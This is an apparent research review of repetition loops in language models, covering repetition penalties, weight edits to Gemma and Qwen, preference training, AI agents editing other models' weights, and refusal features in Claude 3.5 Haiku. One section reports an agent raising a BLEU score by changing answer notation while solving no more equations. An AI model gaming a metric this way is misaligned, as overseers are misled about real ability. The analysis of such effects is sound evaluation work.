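Suppose the correct next token has already appeared and has a score of 20, while the best alternative has not appeared and has a score of 16. A penalty of 1.15 lowers the correct token's score to about 17.4, which is still higher than the alternative's. A penalty of 1.30 lowers it to about 15.4, below the alternative's. Lowering a repeated token's score this far can end a loop, but it can also cause errors in text that has to repeat words, such as a list of constellation names, which uses "Major" and "Minor" more than once.

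Lazaridis and colleagues found that a penalty of at least 1.15 reduced repetition in several cases. To check for side effects, they asked E4B and 31B to write a long program in Rust, a programming language in which the same commands recur often. Each model made 30 attempts at each setting. E4B produced no corrupted code with penalties of 1 and 1.15. At 1.30, 22 of its 30 answers reached the length limit, and at least 20 of them contained invented or invalid code. In one, the model replaced the command `writeln!` with `writable!`, which does not exist. The 31B model wrote clean code at all three settings. The edited E4B, tested only at 1 and 1.15, also wrote clean code.

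In the first version, the researchers attributed the difference to a penalty that grows each time a token recurs, and estimated how strongly each model preferred the correct command to its nearest rival. In the revision, they acknowledged that the standard penalty does not grow with further repeats and that they had not measured the models' preferences. They also withdrew their description of 1.15 as the safest broadly applicable setting, because they had tested only one prompt.

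A penalty had clear benefits in another setting. *Reasoning Again with a Quarter of the Experts* (2026) describes a model that often looped while solving problems after researchers had removed most of its experts. They used a *presence penalty*, which subtracts a fixed amount from the score of any token that has appeared recently. With a penalty of 1.5, the model solved 86 of their development problems, up from 71, and the number of loops at the length limit fell from 44 to 25. The penalty had to cover the last 20,480 tokens because many of the repeated blocks were longer than the default window of 64.

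The penalty contained no solutions to the problems, so if the 15 extra correct answers are not due to chance, the pruned model could already produce them. Loops had most likely prevented it from doing so. This is better evidence of a blocked ability than the Gemma list counts, because it measures correct answers. However, the test involved solving problems rather than recalling facts, and the researchers chose the setting using these same problems.

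### Preference training and other model families

Another way to stop loops is to train the model further. *Antislop* (2025) introduced *Final Token Preference Optimization* (FTPO) to remove overused phrases. Each training example is an unfinished text with a next token the model should avoid and alternatives it should prefer. Training adjusts the model's choice at that one position and is meant to leave the rest of its behaviour unchanged.

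Liquid AI's *Reducing Doom Loops with Final Token Preference Optimization* adapts the method to repetition, under the name Antidoom. Antidoom finds the token that begins a loop and trains the model to prefer a coherent alternative. On an early version of the company's LFM2.5-2.6B model, the share of answers to hard maths and coding prompts that looped fell from 10.2% to 1.4%. The company also reports higher benchmark scores, which it attributes to the reduction in loops. Liquid AI uses "doom loop" for repetition in general, whereas Lazaridis and colleagues use "doom looping" only for a model that keeps revising the same uncertain fact.

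Lazaridis and colleagues compared this training with weight edits on Qwen3.5-4B, a model from a different family. Prompts that made Gemma loop might not do the same to Qwen, so they looked for new ones in the Antidoom training data. They used one set of prompts to choose an edit, which inverts 100 neurons in layer 12, and tested it on 400 others.

By the authors' own detector, the unedited model looped on 74 of the 400 prompts and the edited model on 42. The edit ended 56 loops and caused 24 new ones. Liquid AI's detector, which also catches longer repeated passages, found a drop from 181 to 104.

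FTPO worked far better here. Neither detector found any loops when training was stopped early. After a full pass through the data, some loops remained and the model lost much of its ability, with its GSM8K score falling from 88.2% to 15.4%.

After the weight edit, benchmark scores were generally close to or above their original level, and the GSM8K score rose to 95.2%. The cause of this gain is uncertain because the researchers did not count loops on GSM8K. Loops may have been cutting off correct solutions. If this were the whole explanation, the early-stopped FTPO model should have gained at least as much, since it had no detected loops on the 400 prompts, but it scored 89.8% on GSM8K.

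FTPO did not reduce the number of loops in E4B's 96 held-out answers. It ended four loops but caused four others, leaving the total at 18. The researchers could generate only 2,080 training examples for E4B, compared with 20,000 for Qwen, which may explain part of the difference between the two models' results.

Their last trial used LFM2.5-1.2B-Thinking, another Liquid AI model. Zeroing 100 neurons in layer 14 reduced the number of held-out runs that looped from four of nine to one of nine, but one of five random edits did equally well. The selected edit also lowered the score on WinoGrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to, by 6.4 points. The researchers treat the result only as a sign that such edits are feasible in other models.

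For Qwen, the weight edit stopped 111 of the 181 original loops, according to Liquid AI's detector. The model then finished naturally in 57 of those cases and kept writing until the length limit in the other 54. Early-stopped FTPO ended all 181 loops, but 113 of those answers still ran to the limit. Some of the answers that reached the limit may have been useful but needed more room, while in others the model may have kept correcting itself without repeating the same words.

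## What remained after the loops were removed

Because many answers were cut off at 1,536 tokens, Lazaridis and colleagues reran the Gemma models with limits of 4,096 and 8,192 tokens. They used the three prompts that had produced all the original loops (the constellations, *Firefly* and *The Wire*), with eight seeds per prompt and thinking on, so each version of a model gave 24 answers at each limit.

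The edits kept working in the two smaller models. Before editing, each model looped in six of 24 answers. After editing, E2B looped in one of 24 and E4B in none. In every long setting, at least 46 of each model's 48 answers ended naturally. An answer can end naturally and still be a bad list, for example if it fills its last 41 lines with Volans and stops at 88.

The larger models, 26B and 31B, often reached the limit while still revising a single uncertain fact, a failure called *doom looping*. In one example, the model proposed "The Detail" as the title of the sixth episode of the first season of *The Wire*, then wrote "no". Later it wrote "I am looping" and that it would just list the titles correctly, but it still did not settle on a sixth title. It had correctly rejected "The Detail", which is the second episode. The sixth is "The Wire".

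Such passages could last for 1,500 to 3,000 tokens. Some then turned into loops in which the model repeated its own correction word for word until it reached the length limit. In others the model kept producing new phrases, such as "I must be hallucinating" and "Let me start over", so the loop detector flagged nothing.

The table combines the two limits, so each row covers 48 answers.

| Model | Repetition penalty | Tight loop | Soft loop | Hit the limit without a detected loop | Ended naturally |
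|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26B, unedited | None | 17 | 0 | 17 | 14 |
| 26B, edited | None | 6 | 4 | 29 | 9 |
| 26B, unedited | 1.15 | 12 | 1 | 6 | 29 |
| 26B, edited | 1.15 | 14 | 0 | 2 | 32 |
| 31B, unedited | None | 24 | 2 | 6 | 16 |
| 31B, edited | None | 10 | 2 | 26 | 10 |
| 31B, unedited | 1.15 | 4 | 9 | 17 | 18 |
| 31B, edited | 1.15 | 2 | 5 | 19 | 22 |

Without a penalty, the edit to 31B reduced tight loops from 24 to 10, but answers that hit the limit without a detected loop rose from 6 to 26. Natural endings fell from 16 to 10, which could be chance, especially since the same seeds appear at both limits. The rise from 6 to 26 is too large to dismiss as chance. The edit to 26B had a similar effect.

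The repetition penalty did more than the edit to help the models finish. In the 26B model, the penalty alone raised the number of natural endings from 14 to 29, and adding the edit raised it only to 32. In the first version of the paper, Lazaridis and colleagues called the edit and the penalty complementary, but on these totals the edit contributes little to finishing.

They also counted every answer that reached the token limit as doom looping, which is too broad. With the penalty, the edited 31B ended about five of 24 answers naturally at a limit of 4,096 tokens and 15 at 8,192, so many of the answers that failed at the lower limit apparently just needed more tokens. Without the penalty, it ended five naturally at either limit.

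### The knowledge-precision explanation

The first version of the paper described the remaining failure as "fundamentally a knowledge-precision problem rather than a removable circuit". On this view, the model cannot reliably recall the title of the sixth episode. Before the edit, it often repeated some title early on, which masked the gap. Now that the edit prevents this repetition, the model keeps searching for a title it doesn't have.

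Lazaridis and colleagues also could not explain why missing knowledge should stop a model from committing to an answer. They suggested that facts might have lost precision through pruning, which removes parts of a model, or distillation, which trains a model on the outputs of a larger one. They called this a hypothesis and said their experiments do not establish it.

They report no test of whether the title is in the weights, and two of their results don't fit the explanation well. E2B and E4B are smaller and presumably store fewer episode titles, yet they almost always finish. If missing facts were enough to cause doom looping, these models should have the most trouble. Perhaps a model loops only when it knows enough to reject "The Detail" but not enough to replace it, and the smaller models finish because they don't notice their mistakes and so don't try to revise them.

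The constellation results are harder to reconcile with the explanation. At 4,096 tokens, the unedited 31B wrote a complete list of all 88 on five of eight seeds, but the edited model did so on only one. With the penalty and 8,192 tokens, each version produced a correct list on four seeds. The weights hold the names before and after the edit, so for this prompt at least, missing knowledge can't explain why the edited model so often failed to finish.

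### Other explanations and how to test them

At least four other explanations are possible. The title may be stored in the weights, but the model may be unable to recall it. The model may lack a rule for stopping when it is unsure. The edit may have damaged something the model needs to finish. Or the self-correction may come from a different behavioural circuit than the one that caused the original loops.

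Three experiments would help distinguish these explanations: putting the missing title in the prompt, telling the model that it may leave a gap, and giving an unedited model the same token limit. The table shows the results expected under each explanation.

| Explanation | Title in the prompt | Permission to leave a gap | Unedited model, same limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing knowledge | Finishes with the right title | Finishes with a gap, if it can tell that it doesn't know | Also fails |
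| Recall failure | Finishes with the right title | Finishes with a gap, if it can tell that it can't recall | Also fails |
| No rule for stopping | Settles this title, then gets stuck on the next doubtful one | Finishes with a gap | Also fails |
| Damage from the edit | May still fail to finish | Little change | Finishes more often |
| Second circuit | May keep correcting itself | Little change | Also fails |

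Distinguishing missing knowledge from a recall failure would require other questions about the same episode. Putting the title in the prompt would not help, because the model could copy it in either case.

Lazaridis and colleagues report only the comparison with unedited models. Without a penalty, the unedited 31B hit the limit in 32 of its 48 answers and the unedited 26B in 34, so the edits did not create the problem. However, the edit to 31B seems to have worsened its answers to the constellation prompt. On the seeds where the edited model failed, it no longer checked for names beginning with W to Z before writing its list, and then fell into a doom loop.

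This prompt may account for the whole fall in 31B's natural endings. 31B lost four complete lists on it at 4,096 tokens, while natural endings across all three prompts fell by an average of three at each limit. Zeroing 1,062 neurons could easily have disturbed the final check. Matched random edits at the longer limits would show whether any edit of that size has the same effect, but Lazaridis and colleagues report them only at 1,536 tokens.

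The researchers also looked for a second circuit in 26B. They disabled experts that were active around phrases such as "Actually" and "Let's try again", along with the three experts they had already removed. The late tight loops stopped, but the model got stuck on "Zapdos" in five of eight Pokémon lists, although that prompt had caused no loops before, and new loops appeared on *Firefly*. The researchers concluded that these experts probably help with checking and reasoning in general. That is plausible, but one failed attempt is weak evidence against a separate circuit, particularly in 26B, where even the selected edit did no better than random ones on the held-out test.

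### Evidence from other reasoning models

A model can get stuck in a loop without lacking any fact. In *Circular Reasoning*, Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) built a set of 700 problems that don't depend on obscure facts, including long division, the Tower of Hanoi and logical paradoxes. A DeepSeek reasoning model based on Qwen2.5-14B fell into repeating whole statements on 37% of them, while the ordinary instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-14B never did.

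Duan and colleagues found that such loops often begin when the model can't find a solution but keeps trying. Words such as "But" and "Wait" become unusually frequent just before the repetition starts. In one answer they traced sentence by sentence, the model was cycling through the same ideas well before it repeated any text exactly.

If Gemma's loops develop in the same order, that would explain why the edits replaced one failure with another. An edit that prevents exact repetition would not stop the earlier circling, so the model would continue in new words until it reached the limit.

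Distillation could also cause loops without erasing any facts. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) found in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* that distilled models often loop even when the models they learned from rarely do. They attribute this to a mismatch between the training data and what the distilled model learned from it. They also found that larger models tend to loop less. However, Duan and colleagues found no clear link with size, and in Gemma 4 it was the larger models that doom looped.

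The published experiment closest to putting the missing title in the prompt uses school maths. *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2025) removed one necessary number from each of 582 problems and compared the answers with those to the original problems. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, wrote an average of 1,226 tokens when it had the number and 3,246 when it didn't. OpenAI's o1 went from 348 to 838. The reasoning models often detected early that something was missing, but kept writing.

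Supplying the missing information can therefore greatly shorten the reasoning. This result can't establish whether Gemma has stored the title, because the problems use invented numbers that no model could have recalled.

The experiment also suggests that missing information isn't enough to cause the circling. GPT-4o, which OpenAI did not train specifically for reasoning, wrote about 200 tokens whether or not the problem included the number. In 47% of the incomplete problems, it pointed out the gap and declined to answer, or asked for the number, compared with 16.5% for DeepSeek-R1. A trained habit of reconsidering, with no rule for when to stop, explains this difference better than a lack of knowledge. The habit doesn't always have this effect, since o1 pointed out the gap and responded in one of these ways in 56% of cases.

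Telling a model that it may leave a gap might not be enough either. *Beyond Solving Math Quiz* (2025) reports tests that explicitly prompted reasoning models to ask for missing information. In about 20% of the failures on problems with a missing premise, the model recognised that it needed to ask but never did. Its reasoning was also much longer when it failed to ask. Leaving one line of a list blank may be easier than stopping to ask a question, so the Gemma models might do better if told they may leave gaps.

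*Search-o1* (2025) describes a system that lets a reasoning model search for outside information when it lacks knowledge, and reports gains on general-knowledge questions. Giving 26B and 31B a similar tool for the list of *The Wire* episodes would closely resemble the experiment that included the title in the prompt.

Given these results, the lack of a stopping rule is at least as likely a cause as missing knowledge, and both could easily contribute. Lazaridis and colleagues suggest training the models to stop gracefully when they are uncertain, which could help even if the weights hold every title.

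### Finishing without the right answer

*The Wire* has 60 episodes. Suppose a model has stored 59 of the titles and, while still reasoning, falls into a doom loop over the sixth. It reaches the limit before writing the list, so the user gets no titles. If an edit or a penalty ends the loop, the model can write the 59 titles that the loop had blocked, but the sixth entry will still be blank or a guess.

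A repetition penalty could even make the correct title less likely. "The Wire" is already in the prompt as the name of the series, so the penalty lowers the probability of this correct title as well as that of "The Detail". Titles the model has not yet mentioned become more likely, whether or not they are real.

A model can also finish by making something up. Fan and colleagues asked DeepSeek-R1 "What is the value of a?" with no other information, and it answered 2 after thousands of tokens.

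For the same reason, a count of natural endings can't show how many facts an edit recovered. On the *Wire* prompt, with the penalty and 8,192 tokens, the edited 31B ended four of eight answers naturally, while the unedited model ended one. Lazaridis and colleagues do not report how many of the titles in those answers were correct.

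## Weight edits made by AI agents: gains with and without an obstacle to remove

Several experiments from November 2026 did count right answers before and after an edit. In these, AI agents designed the edits.

The first of these edits came from Takehi and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), in the research post *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*. In *weight-space programming*, a language model reads another network's weights and rewrites them directly, without the gradients used in ordinary training. They had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra edit Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small reasoning model. The task is very open. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026) repeats the experiment with Anthropic's Claude as the editor, and its instructions begin: "Make this model better at math by editing its weights, without training or gradients."

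Astra worked in a Python session and was limited to 50 forward passes (runs of the model). *Self-WSP* (2026), a later study in which Qwen edits itself, reports that Astra could check its edits only on practice questions and never saw the tests.

Astra changed 131,072 weights in layers 15 and 19. On MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems, Qwen's score rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. The share of answers that reached the 32,768-token limit fell from 93% to 33.1%.

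Syed (2026), in *A Bias in Disguise*, compared the weights before and after to work out what Astra had done. In each of the two layers, it changed the down-projection columns of 64 neurons. If $W$ stands for those columns and $u$ for a vector of length 1, the edit is

$$W' = W - 6\,u u^{\top} W$$

The term $u u^{\top} W$ is the part of each column of $W$ that lies along $u$. The edit therefore multiplies that part by −5 and leaves the rest of the column unchanged. Before the edit, the 64 neurons wrote about 40% to 56% more along this direction in looping answers than in finished ones. This is a removal edit by sign inversion, because Astra found a component that grows stronger during loops and reversed it.

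### How many of the finished answers were right

After the edit, 33.1% of answers reached the limit and 66.9% finished. If all the right answers were among those that finished, 72% of the finished answers were right. The real figure may be slightly lower, because the scoring seems to have credited some unfinished answers. Before the edit, 7.9% of answers were scored as right although only 7% finished.

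Syed reran the edited model with the same settings and counted a right answer only if it had finished. Of the answers, 67.8% finished and 76.8% of those were right, for a score of 52.1%.

The remaining third would probably have been right less than three times out of four, because problems on which a model runs on for 32,768 tokens are probably harder for it than the ones it finishes. Syed later added a second edit that made the model stop sooner. The share of finished answers rose by 24 percentage points to 91.8%, but the score rose by only 10.1 points, to 62.2%. If the whole gain came from the additional finished answers, about 42% of them were right, though the second edit may also have changed answers that the model was already finishing.

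Qwen had most of the ability before Astra edited its weights. Turning off thinking raises the unedited model's score on MATH-500 from 7.9% to 41.0%, which is about four fifths of the gain that Takehi and colleagues report. The rest may come from the usual benefit of reasoning at length, which Qwen could get only once it was able to finish.

The size of the gain also depends heavily on the settings. Takehi and colleagues allowed very long answers and used a presence penalty of 1.5. With a limit of 8,192 tokens and no penalty, Syed found that the same edit raised the score only from 15.6% to 24.0%. The edited model still reasons at length, with a median answer of about 23,000 tokens under the original settings.

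### A repair that contains no solutions

Syed also looked for a way to stop the loops with less training. Qwen answered the practice problems with thinking off. Syed kept 7,111 of its correct answers, rewrote them in the thinking-mode format and trained a small number of weights on them. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, training 140 weights raised the thinking-mode score from 15.4% to 39.0%. When Syed trained 1,398 weights, 50 examples worked nearly as well as the full set.

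Most of the weights that Syed's method selected for this larger edit lie in four columns. Each column determines what one channel of an attention layer writes to the residual stream. The activation of each of these four channels barely changes from token to token, so changing its column adds nearly the same vector at every token.

To test this, Syed trained only those four columns, calculated the vectors they added in the first three layers, and added those vectors to the unedited model without changing any weights. With the vectors added, the model scored 45.8% on the first 96 problems, compared with 42.7% for the model with the edited columns and 11.5% for the unedited model.

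The three vectors were the same for every problem, so they could not have supplied the solution to each one. They made the model more likely to finish, and the solutions came from the weights it already had. With thinking off, Syed's edited models scored between 40.2% and 41.4%, about the same as the original.

The push doesn't make the model stop at a random point. Syed took the edited model's finished answers and measured the probability that the unedited model would end its thinking at the same place. This probability was above one half in 94% of the answers. The unedited model was likely to stop once its thinking was complete, but it seldom got that far on its own.

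Astra's edit acts differently because the amount it adds depends on the text, and it might in principle have added some of Astra's own mathematical knowledge. Astra can write knowledge into weights. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) asked it for a network that recognises handwritten digits. All the weights started at zero and Astra had no access to the images, so all the information about digits in its networks came from Astra. The networks were right 49.6% of the time on average, compared with 10% for guessing.

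There is no sign that this happened in Qwen. *Self-WSP* reports that Astra computed the direction for its best edit from Qwen's activations. With thinking off, the edited model scored 37.2% on MATH-500, compared with 41.0% for the original. The drop could be chance, but new mathematical knowledge should have produced a rise. Goworek and colleagues likewise attribute the maths gain to stopping the loops.

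Takehi and colleagues did not compare Astra's edit with random edits of the same size, as both Koltcov and colleagues and Syed point out. Syed did train weights at random positions. The score reached only 16.3% with 1,398 of them, compared with 42.9% for chosen positions, but it reached 43.4% with 139,750, which is roughly the size of Astra's edit. At that size, then, the position of the weights hardly matters if training sets their values. The experiment doesn't show whether random values would also stop the loops.

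### The comparison with Gemma 3

Takehi and colleagues also had Astra edit Gemma 3 270M, a smaller Google model that rarely looped. According to *«Как редактирование генов для нейронных сетей»* (2026), a news report on the Russian site iXBT, Astra found no edit that significantly improved Gemma's maths. The model's mistakes in arithmetic and algebra did not come from a single local fault that an edit could correct.

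This is consistent with the idea that such edits help only when there is an obstacle to remove. But the two models differ in much more than their tendency to loop. Gemma 3 270M has about a third as many weights as Qwen3.5-0.8B, and a different company trained it on different data. Qwen could already solve two fifths of the problems when it answered directly, whereas Gemma may have had little hidden ability. Since the models differed in both looping and ability, we can't tell from this comparison which explains the result. Astra may also have missed an edit that would have worked.

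A better control would use one model and vary only the obstacle. Syed's results with thinking off come close to this, because the model and the problems stay the same while the loops largely disappear. Astra's edit produced a large gain with thinking on, where loops were common, but none with thinking off. Astra designed that edit for thinking mode, though, so this doesn't rule out a different edit improving the answers given without thinking.

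### Sixteen searches on seven benchmarks

Hu and colleagues tried the method on more subjects by having Astra run 16 searches for edits to two Qwen3.5 models, with 0.8 billion and 9 billion weights. Each search allowed 50 requests, and a single request could cover hundreds of answers. Astra saw only development questions. It could keep the original weights at the end of a search, and did so in six of them.

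The instructions listed incorrect knowledge retrieval, calculation errors and unfinished answers among the possible causes of failure, so Astra was free to look for problems other than loops. The instructions also forbade edits that simply made the model skip its thinking or end it early.

The table shows the results for the smaller model on questions Astra had not seen. IFEval tests instruction following, SciBench has university-level science problems, GPQA Diamond has difficult science questions, MMLU-Pro covers many subjects, and MedXpertQA has expert-level medical questions. The last column compares each gain with the gap between the unedited 0.8B and 9B models.

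| Benchmark | Before | After | Gain (points) | Astra's decision | Share of the gap to 9B closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 21.40% | 58.12% | 36.72 | Kept | 54% |
| MATH-500 | 8.35% | 37.80% | 29.45 | Kept | 33% |
| SciBench | 1.38% | 18.49% | 17.11 | Kept | 24% |
| GPQA Diamond | 25.25% | 29.67% | 4.42 | Kept | 8% |
| MMLU-Pro | 34.17% | 35.07% | 0.90 | Discarded | 2% |
| MedXpertQA | 10.57% | 10.81% | 0.24 | Discarded | 1% |

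On a seventh benchmark, SciCode, the smaller model completed none of the 65 chains of programming tasks before or after its edit.

The edit seems to have improved how the model works through a task much more than what it knows. Instruction following and calculation improved greatly, while scores on the broad knowledge test and the medical test barely changed. The larger Qwen model scores much higher on MedXpertQA (34.57%), and the edit closed almost none of that gap.

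The same pattern could appear if the gains depended only on how often the model failed to finish. In Astra's first check on maths, 111 of 128 answers (87%) hit the token limit, compared with 502 of 3,072 (16%) in a large check on medical development questions. A repair that helps the model finish could therefore improve a much larger share of answers in maths, regardless of what the model knows about medicine.

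The SciBench results suggest that looping matters more than subject. The problems require physics and chemistry as well as calculation, yet the score rose by 17 points. The edit that Astra designed for maths raised SciBench by 20.10 points and IFEval by 12.18 points without further changes. An edit made for one subject is unlikely to have supplied the facts for another, so the same obstacle was probably lowering scores on these tests.

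The contents of the maths edit support this, since it contains a preference among thirteen common words and no mathematics. Astra took the model's output vectors for five words of doubt, such as "Wait" and "Maybe", and subtracted those for eight words that move an argument forward, such as "Therefore" and "Next". It then changed the column of one neuron in layer 23 so that, when the neuron fires, it pushes the output away from the words of doubt and towards the other eight.

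Astra's edit gives the neuron something new to write, so it is not strictly a removal edit. The model gave six right answers out of 48 before any edit, four with the neuron zeroed, 20 with Astra's edit, and ten with a random direction of the same size. Astra tried only one random direction, so the evidence is weak, but it suggests that part of the gain came from disturbing that neuron in almost any way.

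The medical check tests more directly whether finishing more answers is enough to raise the score. One candidate edit reduced the number of answers that hit the limit from 502 to 296, so 206 more answers finished. If those had been right as often as the model's other finished answers, the number of correct answers would have risen by about 110. Instead, it fell from 1,376 to 1,356. Perhaps the model had been running on mainly when it didn't know the answer, or perhaps the edit spoiled some answers that used to be right.

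Similarly, the edit that more than quadrupled the model's score on MATH-500 did not help it on 64 problems from the AIME, a difficult American maths competition. The model got none of them right before or after the edit, and they were probably too hard for it.

### Guessing and the multiple-choice tests

Hu and colleagues do not give the scores that guessing would produce, which are needed to interpret the lower rows of the table. GPQA questions have four options, so guessing gives 25%, almost exactly the unedited model's score. MedXpertQA's text questions have ten options, so guessing gives 10%, close to the scores of 10.57% and 10.81% in the table. There was therefore little sign on that test that the model had medical knowledge an edit could bring out.

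On MMLU-Pro, by contrast, the unedited model scored 34.17% on questions with up to ten options. This is well above what guessing would give, so the model had some of the relevant knowledge. Editing did not raise the score, which fits a model that could already express most of its knowledge in its answers.

Guessing could also explain the improvement on GPQA. If an edit let the model finish another 18% of its answers and it guessed on all of them, its score would rise by about 4.4 points. Guessing is a much less likely explanation for the gains on MATH-500 and SciBench, because a model can rarely guess a number or a formula correctly.

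Results for the 9B model fit the same explanation. The model rarely failed to finish an answer, and its largest gain on unseen questions was 3.03 points, on SciBench. On IFEval it gained 1.85 points. In the development check for that edit, the number of answers that hit the token limit fell from 58 to 2 out of 1,920, and correct answers rose by 32. The 56 additional finished answers could account for the whole rise.

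### How much depends on the search

The third of Hu and colleagues' maths searches on the smaller model gained 27.30 points on unseen problems, compared with 29.45 for the best search and 5.00 for the weakest. The three runs were not exact repeats, because the weakest began with instructions to focus on loops, which the researchers broadened only after 46 of the 50 requests.

This spread makes the small gains harder to interpret. If Hu and colleagues had run only the weakest search, the gain on maths would have looked much like the gain on GPQA. They ran only one search for each model on MMLU-Pro and on MedXpertQA. A single failed search could mean that the knowledge was missing, that nothing blocked it, or that Astra overlooked a good edit. Astra discarded its edits in all four searches, which makes bad luck alone a less likely explanation, though the agent and its methods were the same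 each time.

Large gains during a search can also be misleading. One maths edit to the 9B model raised its score on a development set from 54.69% to 84.38%. On MATH-500, where the unedited model already scored 97.70%, the edited model scored 0.35 points lower. Astra had rejected that edit.

The evidence for the smaller model's main maths edit is much stronger. After choosing the edit, Astra tested it on six new sets of development questions, 1,152 in total. Right answers rose from 126 to 484, with 377 changing from wrong to right and 19 from right to wrong. Such a consistent gain is very unlikely to result from selection.

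### A better score without better solutions

An agent can also raise a score without removing an obstacle or adding ability. Koltcov and colleagues asked an agent based on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash to improve Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct on differential equations. They scored the answers with BLEU, which measures how many short sequences of symbols an answer shares with the reference answer.

The answer key puts subscripts and exponents in braces, as in `C_{1}`, but the model usually left the braces out. Because BLEU depends on notation, the model lost marks for correct solutions. The agent discovered this in each of its three runs and found three different edits that changed the notation. The edits raised BLEU by 24% to 32% on new second-order equations, and to 1.8 to 2.5 times its original value on simpler equations with polynomials.

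The researchers separately checked the solutions by substituting them back into the equations, and did not tell the agent the results. On the second-order equations in their first test set, the original model solved 81% and the edited models solved between 76% and 83%. The edited models wrote answers in a form closer to the answer key's, but were no better at solving the equations.

Random edits show that the improvement in notation was specific to the agent's edit. Changing the same number of randomly chosen columns left BLEU for second-order equations almost unchanged, and so did writing a random direction into the columns the agent had edited. A matched random edit can therefore confirm that an edit had a specific effect, but an independent check of the answers is needed to show whether it was the effect that matters.

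The agent did supply some information here, since its 495 worked examples showed which notation the key uses, but choosing between braces and no braces takes only one bit. The model also could not easily use this information in another form. When the researchers asked for the key's notation in the prompt, none of the model's 119 answers to second-order test equations contained `C_{1}`.

When the researchers increased the strength of one notation edit by half, the share of correct solutions dropped from 88% to 40%. BLEU on second-order development equations was still higher than before editing, at 0.542 compared with 0.461.

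### What labelled examples can add

On a second task, the same kind of agent made the model much more accurate. The model had to label the emotion in a Reddit comment as anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness, surprise or neutral. Each label was equally common, so guessing would be right about 14% of the time.

The original model did worse than that, with 8.4% accuracy on the test set, partly because only 39% of its answers were among the listed options. In development, its most common answer was "sympathetic", which was not an option. After editing, accuracy across the three runs was 39.4% to 45.3% on the test set and 45.0% to 47.9% on a second unseen set.

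The obvious obstacle was the model's habit of giving answers that weren't on the list. To test the effect of removing only that habit, the agent edited the weights to raise the scores of all seven labels together. Every answer was then on the list, but accuracy reached only 16.7%, little better than guessing.

The rest of the gain depended on labelled examples. The agent had 2,100 comments with the correct emotion attached, 300 for each label. In one run it used them as follows:

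1. It ran the comments through the model and recorded the final vector $h$ just before each answer.
2. It used ridge regression, a standard statistical method, to find for each emotion $c$ a vector $A_c$ whose match with $h$ indicates that emotion.
3. It wrote these vectors into the rows of the output matrix that score the labels.

The original score for a label is $z_c = w_c \cdot h$, where $w_c$ is the label's row in the output matrix. For most of the labels, the edited score is approximately

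$$z'_c \approx 2\,A_c \cdot h + b_c + u \cdot h$$

where $b_c$ adjusts for how readily the classifier chooses each label, and $u \cdot h$ raises the labels above the rest of the vocabulary. The edit changed seven rows of 1,536 weights, or 10,752 in total.

When the agent replaced the learned vectors with random ones, 97% of the answers were on the list but accuracy was only 16.9%, so the learned directions were essential. The agent's ingenuity mattered less once it had chosen where to put the vectors. Koltcov and colleagues wrote a ridge classifier into the same rows using a fixed procedure instead of an AI agent, and it reached 42.0% accuracy on the test set.

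The argument about information still holds, because this editor had access to the answers for its examples. The 2,100 labels contain up to about 5,900 bits, and the edit added some of that information to the weights. The edit is closer to an insertion than a removal, although it adds a general rule for choosing labels rather than a particular fact.

The labels could not supply everything, however, because for a comment that wasn't among the 2,100, the edited rows can use only what the model has already put into $h$. Koltcov and colleagues conclude that the model's internal state contained information about the emotion that did not reach its answer. There was some evidence of this before any edit, when taking the most probable of the seven labels instead of the model's written answer raised macro-F1 on the test set from 0.099 to 0.179. Macro-F1 is an average over the labels that penalises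 both missed cases and false alarms. With the classifiers in place, it was between 0.396 and 0.451.

It is less clear how much the model understood about emotions. A classifier could learn from 300 joyful comments that "thanks" often goes with joy, and it could apply that rule even if $h$ recorded little more than which words appeared. Fitting the same classifier to word counts would show how much of the accuracy comes from the labels and the vocabulary alone. Only accuracy above that level would be evidence that the original model had an ability it could not express.

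## Switching off "I don't know": experiments on known and unknown names

If researchers switch off a model's habit of declining factual questions, the model will usually give an answer, which they can check against an answer key. This tests factual recall more directly than switching off looping, after which the model may still stop early or run on to the length limit. This section covers only refusals that come from not knowing, not refusals of requests that models have learned to treat as harmful.

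### Declining by default

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic proposed that the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku declines to answer by default and answers only when something inhibits the refusal. One of their examples compares the basketball player Michael Jordan with an invented person, Michael Batkin.

When Haiku continued the text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it wrote "Pickleball", a reasonable guess because such a sentence usually ends with the name of a sport. When a user asked which sport Batkin plays, the model apologised and wrote that it could not find a record of him. It answered "Basketball" when asked the same question about Jordan.

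To find out what made the difference, the researchers trained a second network to break Haiku's activations into *features*, patterns that tend to appear with a recognisable concept. They then estimated how strongly each feature pushed the model towards its next word. Their account has four parts:

1. The format of a conversation with a user activates "can't answer" features, whatever the question. These push the model towards an apology.
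2. An unfamiliar name activates "unknown name" features, which strengthen the push.
3. A familiar name activates "known entity" and "known answer" features, which inhibit the "can't answer" and "unknown name" features.
4. Separately, words to do with sport activate features that push the model towards naming one.

Batkin's name does nothing to inhibit the apology, so the apology wins. Jordan's name inhibits it, and the model answers.

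The researchers also asked Haiku to name a paper by each of two real people. It declined to name one by Josh Batson. For Andrej Karpathy, a better-known researcher, it named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he did not write. The researchers then changed the strength of some features while the model was running.

| Question | Usual answer | Change | Result |
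|---|---|---|---|
| Batkin's sport | Declines | "Known answer" features raised | Names a seemingly random sport, such as chess |
| Jordan's sport | Basketball | "Known answer" features lowered | Sometimes writes words such as "Hypothetical" |
| Jordan's sport | Basketball | "Unknown name" features raised | Still doesn't decline |
| A paper by Batson | Declines | "Known answer" features raised | Invents an answer |
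| A paper by Karpathy | Names a paper he didn't write | "Known answer" features lowered | Eventually declines |

Batkin plays no sport, so removing that refusal could not have produced a true answer. Batson is a fairer test because he has written papers, but Haiku still invented one, most likely because it had not stored any of his titles. The experiment doesn't establish that this was the reason.

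In the Jordan experiments, by contrast, the model has the fact, and lowering the "known answer" features can stop the model from stating it. A refusal can therefore block stored knowledge, at least when researchers cause the refusal. Removing a refusal should help when a model declines a question whose answer it has stored, but none of the five cases starts with such a model.

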